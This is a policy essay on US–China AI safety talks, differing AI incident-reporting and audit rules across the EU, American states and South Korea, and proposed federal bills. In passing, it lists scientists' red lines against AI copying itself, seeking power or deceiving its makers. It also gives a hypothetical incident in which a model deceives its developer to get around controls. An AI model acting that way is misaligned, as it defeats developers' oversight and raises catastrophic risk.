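Chinese developers have made safety promises too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, 17 companies signed the first round of voluntary commitments drawn up by a Chinese government think tank. Zhipu had already joined American developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Seoul commitments are the nearest thing to an agreement between American and Chinese developers, but each company sets its own thresholds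 and no common body checks them. Eight months after the summit, the United States put Zhipu on its export-control list.

### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks let experts try out ideas before their governments have to take a position. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum runs, have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they called for research into verification.

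The red lines show that scientists from rival countries can agree on the main dangers fairly quickly at such meetings. But the scientists did not specify a test for each line or decide what should happen if an AI crossed one. The attack on Hugging Face arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks, but nobody can say for certain without an agreed measure of serious harm.

A second series of dialogues, on AI and national security, is closer to government. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run it since October 2019. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked through scenarios for sorting AI risks into levels and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The incident channel that the two governments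 announced ten months later will need this kind of work.

### Trust, leaks and excuses

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) argues that its dialogue has lasted because of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both governments could see that AI might cause a conflict by accident. This seems a better argument for technical contact than the common one that it builds trust, because it also explains why official talks went ahead in the same month as the accusations of copying. It is harder to show that contact changes policy. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen agreement extends the idea to other military decisions. Experts had discussed military AI for years before both agreements, but the leaders might have reached them without those discussions. Neither country can easily check that the other complies.

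The worry about leaks is reasonable, partly because some supporters of dialogue value it as a source of intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said talks help the United States understand China's AI, its weaknesses and even how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read such remarks, and presumably hope to learn about American weaknesses in return. Both sides then have a reason to send people who reveal very little. It therefore makes sense to begin with definitions and reporting formats, which neither side has to keep secret.

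Talks can also give governments an excuse to do nothing else. Trump praised minimum guardrails the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a sequence of steps at the UN in September, starting with small agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. The two governments have started with the alerts, which require the least of them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would do little to reduce competition.

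This objection has limited force for now, because there is little sign that either government would have accepted binding limits if the talks had not taken place. It would become stronger if public pressure for limits grew and leaders pointed to the talks instead of agreeing to limits.

The governments could use a small exercise to test whether the channel is more than symbolic. Each side would separately decide which of the same 50 invented incidents call for an alert, and the two would then compare answers. They would have to allow for chance agreement, because if each side sent alerts for a random 30% of cases, they would still agree on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of them. Agreement well above 58% would mean that they had a usable definition, and otherwise they could see which terms to fix. Neither side would have to reveal a model, a secret test or a real incident. Trump and Xi are due to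 meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could set a date for the exercise.

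## What it costs when AI rules and tests differ

American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident. The European Union and several American states already have their own definitions, and a developer that sells in all these places has to follow all of them. The largest developers can easily afford the extra paperwork. Gaps between the definitions are probably a bigger problem, because an incident can meet one government's definition and not another's.

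### One model in four places

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using $3 \times 10^{26}$ computing operations and offers it in the EU, California, Illinois and South Korea. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is already in force. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. The European and American details below come mainly from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

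| | EU (Code of Practice) | California | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | From $10^{25}$ operations, or smaller ones that the AI Office names | Above $10^{26}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | From $10^{26}$ |
| **Risks to assess** | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | As in California | Safety risks throughout the model's life |
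| **Incidents to report** | Deaths, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, serious security breaches, rights violations | Mostly those that cause actual harm, plus some deception by models | Much as in California | No list, but developers need a system for handling incidents |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours or 15 days | None fixed |
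| **Outside review** | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not required |

The table lists two deadlines for Illinois because the Future of Privacy Forum gives 72 hours and CSIS gives 15 days. They may have read different versions of the bill. A cautious developer would plan for 72 hours.

One document can cover much of what different AI rules require. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all expect developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. In May 2026, CIO Dive reported, OpenAI released a single governance framework that responds to both California's law and the EU Code. It explains how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and responds to incidents, and these procedures do not have to differ between jurisdictions.

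Other work has to be done separately for each place:

- Incident reports go to different authorities, with different definitions and deadlines.
- The EU expects an assessment of large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out.
- New York and Illinois require large developers to keep filings about their ownership and business up to date.
- American frameworks generally require developers to keep records for five years after a model's life ends, while the EU requires ten years.

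California tried to limit duplicate audits when it passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations" and publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. Where practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports written for similar requirements elsewhere. An audit done for Illinois could therefore also be useful in California.

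### What duplication costs a company

Economists have studied the cost of differing standards mostly for physical goods. In *No Double Standards*, Schmidt and Steingress (2022) matched a database of equivalent national standards with trade data and found that trade in the products covered grew when countries harmonised their standards. Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson (2005) surveyed firms in 16 developing countries and put the fixed cost of meeting foreign standards at about $425,000 per firm, or 4.7% of the firm's value added.

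However, different standards do not always reduce trade. Moenius (2004) found that shared standards increased trade, and that a country's own standards also tended to go with more imports of manufactured goods. A likely reason is that foreign firms can learn what buyers want from a published standard instead of having to find out themselves, so even an unusual standard can be better for exporters than having nothing in writing.

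The trade percentages do not apply directly to AI. A manufacturer facing a second electrical standard may have to redesign its product and run a separate production line, while an AI developer facing a second reporting rule mostly has to write another report. Trade statistics also record goods in much more detail than online services. Fixed costs are probably hardest on small firms in AI too.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance with the AI Act, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or roughly 5% to 9% of its price. A supporting study put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. That is more than a company would earn from selling one €170,000 AI system, but if it sold 100, the cost would be €1,930 to €3,300 for each. These forecasts were made before the Act was final,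 and many companies already had a quality management system. But a small company that has to set up a second one for another market pays most of the fixed cost again.

Differing rules are a smaller burden for established frontier developers than for new ones. If each of ten governments' rules costs a developer $10 million, the total is 1% of spending for a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI over three years, but half the funds of a new company with $200 million. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the audits and pre-release evaluations that OpenAI proposed for the United States a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier. The American state laws reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

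For a large developer, waiting may cost more than paperwork. If a new model would earn $400 million a month, a week's delay costs over $90 million. Two governments that each want a week of testing could save the developer that much by testing at the same time. They could save it as much if the second government relied on the first's results, but the second would then lose the chance to find something the first had missed.

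### Incidents that fall between definitions

The differences are more worrying for safety. The table applies two existing definitions and one from a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, to three imaginary incidents.

| | California | EU Code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days | Report |
| A model in real use deceives its developer to get around controls, which greatly increases the risk of catastrophe | Report | Probably no report until it causes harm | Report |
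| A model violates many people's fundamental rights | No report | Report within 15 days | No report |

Model theft is the clearest gap. Stolen weights could be very dangerous but may not cause any harm for months. A definition that applies only once harm occurs leaves the authorities little time to prevent it.

Different definitions also make it hard to tell whether incidents are becoming more common. Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents in a year. Of these, 30 meet only the EU's definition, 20 meet only California's, 10 meet both and 40 meet neither. The EU counts 40 and California counts 30. Adding the two counts gives 70, but developers have reported only 60 separate incidents, and no government knows about the other 40.

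Differing rules also make it hard to compare models. The government institutes' joint tests showed how much scores depend on the test procedure, and most of these laws let the developer choose the procedure. Khan points out that the voluntary commitments, the EU Code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer could publish a thorough risk assessment under each of them, and readers would still have no good way to compare its model with a competitor's.

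Companies might also look for the easiest rules. Moving headquarters would not help much, because a developer generally has to follow the rules wherever it offers its model, but it could more easily choose a lenient auditor. Under SB 813, each auditing organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the developer may pay for its assessment. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. A developer that could quietly consult all five and publish only the best result would get a pass about 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$).

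SB 813 offers some protection against developers shopping around for an auditor who will pass their model. Auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result, and the agency can suspend those with conflicts of interest. But auditors' yearly reports to the state cover their methods and funding, and need not list the models they rejected. Developers also have a reason to seek a pass, since courts may consider an audit when someone sues over harm from a model. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they start would remove most of the benefit of shopping around.

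### Why some differences are worth keeping

Variety among tests hurts safety when a developer can choose the easiest, but the same five auditors could make the public safer if developers had to satisfy more than one. Two independent auditors who each miss 20% of dangerous models would both miss only 4%. In practice they would probably share some methods and mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

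Computing thresholds already differ between EU and American state laws. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and around 15 with between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$, according to CSIS. The EU's rules cover all of them, while the American state laws cover only the three above $10^{26}$. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. If he was right, a worldwide threshold of $10^{26}$ could miss dangerous models in every country. The EU's AI Office can extend the rules to individual models below the EU's threshold, which gives it some protection against this mistake.

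Legislators can also try different methods. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits. New York and California both considered compulsory outside review and dropped it. By 2029, researchers may be able to see whether auditors in Illinois found problems that the other states missed. But they can learn from these differences only if the states record incidents in comparable ways, which is an argument for agreeing on definitions before methods.

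The first draft of the federal rules, published in June 2026, exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded lab with no products could have trained frontier models without any duties. Congress corrected this in a later bill, whose basic duties apply to any developer that crosses the computing threshold, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Fixing such a mistake in an international standard could take years.

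A common test can also stay in use after a better one is available, because developers that have built their software around it may resist switching. Competition between tests keeps alternatives available, as it did with mobile phone standards. Having alternatives matters less for report formats and definitions, because developers mainly need to use the same ones.

### How rules converge without an agreement

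Governments can end up with similar rules without negotiating. In *Trading Up* (1995), Vogel described how California's strict limits on car emissions spread. Congress tightened the national limits to match California's, and California then tightened its own again. Vogel called this the California effect. Bradford (2012) described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it.

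According to Bradford, companies follow one market's rules everywhere only if that market is large, its regulator is able and willing to set strict rules, and its customers cannot easily move. It must also be cheaper for the company to have one product than several. Suppose following a European rule would cost a developer $200 million a year everywhere, or $60 million only in Europe. If a separate European version costs another $300 million a year, the total is $360 million, so the developer follows the rule everywhere. But if a simple filter can separate European users for $10 million, the total is only $70 million, so the developer follows the rule only in Europe.

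Rules on training, testing before release and security of weights should spread fairly well across borders, because a developer usually trains a model once and keeps the weights under one security system. Rules on what a chatbot may say are easier to apply country by country. A duty to report incidents to a European office doesn't by itself give American officials those reports.

A company can also leave a market, or delay a product there. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. A strict rule does not spread to other markets through companies that choose not to sell where it applies.

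American states have also copied each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same core template. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework.

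However, the states did not converge on the strictest rule. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this. CSIS found that the more modest approaches, which mirror what companies already do, became law. Such rules are easier to converge on, but they may require little that the leading developers had not already accepted.

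Illinois may become an exception, because an auditor can hardly check only the part of a company's safety framework that applies there. One state's requirement could therefore lead to audits that benefit everyone, though developers could still keep most of the results private.

### Three federal bills

Congress could replace the state rules with a single federal set. Three proposals were under discussion in late 2026. The table uses *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) for the FRONTIER Act; *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) for the Senate draft; and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) for the SAFE AI Act.

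| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | House bill, July | Draft, September | Outline, November |
| **Main duties** | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | A duty of care | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency |
| **Power to stop a model** | Temporary orders if a catastrophe may be imminent | Power to block unsafe models | Emergency power over serious and immediate dangers |
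| **State laws** | Overrides state rules on the same subjects | Overrides state AI laws | Lets states go further |

The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplication the most within the United States. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the bill's heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether it reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private verifier would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against some chance of 50 deaths. Two verifiers could easily disagree on this value judgement, which is much like those that lawmakers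 left to Europe's standards committee.

Overriding state laws could also leave the public less protected. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its sweeping override of state laws makes it worse than no law. Khan warns that under OpenAI's similar plan, Congress could cancel state laws before federal testers have working standards, leaving the public without the protection of either in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is ready.

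The SAFE AI Act avoids that gap because it sets only a minimum. Developers would still have to comply with stricter state rules, so the Act would save them less money, but states could keep experimenting. A shared federal incident form that states agreed to accept would provide some of the savings without stopping the experiments.

None of the three is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even if one passed, a developer would face different thresholds, risks and deadlines in Europe.

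### A common reporting form

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a voluntary form on which companies answer the same questions about how they follow the AI code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers, and a company could reuse much of the material in its reports to different governments.

The form makes companies' practices easier to find but not much easier to compare. OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had examined its model GPT-4o. These figures give some sense of the company's effort, but another company could answer the same question with a different kind of number. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI answered only "yes".

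The OECD is piloting a second version of the form. It could include questions about how many incidents of each type a company had, using shared definitions, and how much of its models' activity it monitored. Regulators would also have to accept the form in place of part of their own paperwork, since companies otherwise have little reason to fill in another one carefully. Regulators could do this without agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release.
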